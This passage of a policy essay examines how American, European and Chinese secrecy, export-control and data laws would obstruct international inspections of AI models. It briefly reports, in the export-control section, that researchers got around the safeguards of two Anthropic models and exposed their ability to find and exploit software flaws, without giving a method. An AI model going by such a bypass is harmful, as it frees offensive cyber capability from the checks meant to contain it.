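American export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a brief look at an object is not necessarily a release, because it may not reveal the underlying technology. A Chinese inspector could therefore probably count chips and read serial numbers without a licence.

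Giving the inspector the weights would probably count as a release, but the operator would need a licence only if the weights were controlled. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned a rule that would have put the weights of the most advanced models on its control list.

The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. It sent one to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use the company's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws.

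Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls nearly three weeks after the first letter, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

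While the June letter was in force, a Chinese inspector would have needed a licence to type even one question into either model. Lawyers doubt that the department had the power to require one. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. It also cites a bill in Congress that would have been unnecessary if the department already had this power. The department's best reply is probably that remote use allows *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing, because the rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from deemed exports even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

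The department regularly sends private letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A new letter could block an inspection on the morning that inspectors were due to test a model. Since the government does not publish these letters, the inspectors might be unable to check whether the operator's excuse was genuine. Chinese ministries can similarly tell a developer, without warning, that its data are classed as "important data".

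The American rules on releasing new models are also secret. In early August 2026 the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for reviewing the most advanced models, but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. It notes that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, the same author, Conner (2026), asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Chinese negotiators would need an answer before they could rely on an American promise to let inspectors test a model.

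### Americans' personal data

The Justice Department's *Data Security* page describes its programme on sensitive data as "effectively export controls". The programme's rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and restricts deals that would give China and several other "countries of concern" access to Americans' personal data in bulk. The threshold is 100 people for human genetic data, 10,000 for health or financial data, and 100,000 for ordinary identifiers. The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or stripped of names. A file of chatbot conversations that revealed the health of 12,000 Americans would exceed the threshold, and a similar file would exceed the Chinese threshold for sensitive information.

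This rule would obstruct an inspection much less than one would expect from the numbers. It mainly restricts commercial arrangements, such as selling data or hiring a supplier, and an official inspection is not one. It also exempts US government business and transfers under an international agreement that the United States has joined. Examples in the text reproduced by CustomsMobile (2025) include agreements with China on customs, tax, criminal evidence and science. An AI agreement could use the same exemption without changing the rule. China's ban on giving data to foreign law enforcement bodies has no such exception for companies.

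### Exceptions in earlier inspection agreements

The United States insisted on a broad exception when it accepted wider nuclear inspections. Its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, in force since January 2009, has a national security exclusion that lets American officials keep inspectors away from activities of "direct national security significance" and from any place or information associated with them. The United States decides for itself what qualifies. Apart from this exclusion, the protocol gives the agency wider access than China's Additional Protocol does.

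The exclusion hinders nuclear inspectors little, since everyone already knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. The same wording in an AI agreement could keep inspectors out of any data centre where the Pentagon or an intelligence agency runs models. The United States would then be asking China to accept the same uncertainty that American officials would fear at Chinese military sites.

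Congress was even more protective when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, although the Convention contains no such exception. The Senate also prohibited inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country.

The owner of an American site can delay an inspection further by refusing entry. Under the 1998 law, officials then need a warrant, and for a challenge inspection they must show a judge probable cause. A judge might not issue a warrant within the 24 hours that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, especially if the accusation rested on Chinese intelligence that Beijing would not explain.

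### What companies withhold for commercial reasons

An American company might also refuse to disclose information that no secrecy law protects. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examine internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could "accelerate other AI developers".

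METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. This resembles managed access, because readers could see where something was missing. But METR's staff had seen the evidence before Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic would want to withhold the same material from a Chinese government inspector, who would report to Beijing.

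Congress could require companies to disclose more, but the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them. An American engineer who gave an inspector trade secrets without the employer's permission, knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, could face up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act.

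### The European Union

The EU's AI Act already generally requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, which would be useful in a model report, and to give the details to the European Commission's AI Office on request. However, the act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's founding treaties also allow a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France would therefore decide under its own secrecy law whether to give China access to a French military cluster, and the Commission could not promise that access.

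Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only the information they strictly need. It lets them share confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The EU does not seem to have such an arrangement with China for AI, but an international AI agreement could create one.

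Personal data would be more difficult to share. The Commission has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a European company sending data there usually has to sign standard contract clauses and show that Chinese law will not undermine the protections in them. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because it had let staff in China view European users' data remotely without showing that the data would stay protected. TikTok appealed. The same objection would apply if a treaty body's staff in Beijing viewed a European chatbot's conversation logs from there.

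Binding agreements between public authorities can replace the contract clauses if they protect people's rights. The EU also has two counterparts to China's ban on answering foreign authorities, and both allow exceptions under treaties. Under EU data protection law, a foreign authority's order for personal data is enforceable if it is based on an international agreement. France's blocking statute, which restricts the disclosure of economic and technical information, is also subject to international agreements.

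### How China differs

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the categories | Broad; many detailed lists are unpublished | Broad for classification; detailed for data and most exports; AI framework unpublished | Detailed for personal data; national security undefined |
| Who decides | Secrecy administration, Cyberspace Administration and ministries, under Party leadership | The president and authorised officials; Commerce and Justice Departments | Member states on security; Commission and independent regulators on AI and data |
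| Court review | Limited, and some security decisions are final | Available for most decisions, though judges often defer; narrow for export controls | Available in national and EU courts |
| Challenges by companies | Second review of a refused data export; lawsuits over most penalties | Anthropic won one case over a security designation and lost another | Nuctech challenged an EU demand for data but failed to suspend it |

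The Anthropic cases show that a US court can reject the government's national security justification. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found the designation unlawful, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

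The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation made under a different law, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the vote was 2–1, and the majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk. Even so, Anthropic had forced officials to defend their reasons in public, which no Chinese AI company seems to have done with the Ministry of State Security.

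American courts have less power over export controls, which would matter more to an inspection. *50 U.S.C. § 4821* (Justia, 2024) exempts most export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. One of Anthropic's customers, which had staff in Canada, sued over the June letter partly on the ground that officials had exceeded their powers.

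Independent courts could also delay an AI agreement. In 2017 the EU's highest court found that a planned agreement to send air passengers' data to Canada violated fundamental rights, and the two sides had to renegotiate it. An American developer could ask a judge to keep Chinese inspectors out. A private company in China would have little chance of stopping an inspection that the Party leadership wanted, so China could probably open a commercial data centre to inspectors faster than the United States could.

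The greater problem in China is that people cannot work out the legal limits for themselves. A Chinese engineer's lawyer often cannot see the relevant secrecy list or the judgment in an espionage case, while an American engineer's lawyer can read the export control list and the records of earlier trials, most of which are public. The secret American framework for AI models has narrowed that difference, but it covers far less than the Chinese lists do.

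### The argument that Western restrictions are the greater barrier

Chinese commentators often blame the United States. In *The Folly of Restricting Cross-Border Data Flows*, Zhang (2025), a researcher at a Beijing think tank, argues that the United States presumes China is a risk. Zhang cites export controls, investment reviews and American companies' refusal to give China access to their models and training data. On this view, such restrictions have worsened the atmosphere for cooperation on AI and could split the world into separate technological blocs.

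This argument has some merit. The American data rule names China, while China's export rules formally apply to every foreign country. The June letter applied equally to all foreigners, but one of its two legal grounds was a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. A Chinese inspector in Texas would also face suspicion that a British inspector would not.

But Zhang writes mainly about trade and does not discuss China's own controls on data exports. The article criticises an American framework for controlling AI exports that Washington had abandoned two months earlier. It proposes limited exchanges on deepfakes, self-driving cars and the labelling of AI-generated content, which would not require either country to open a frontier developer's data centre.

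Beijing could find out how much American law would obstruct inspections by asking for two written assurances. The Justice Department could confirm that its exemption for international agreements covers AI inspections, and the Commerce Department could promise not to use private letters to stop an inspection that both governments had approved.
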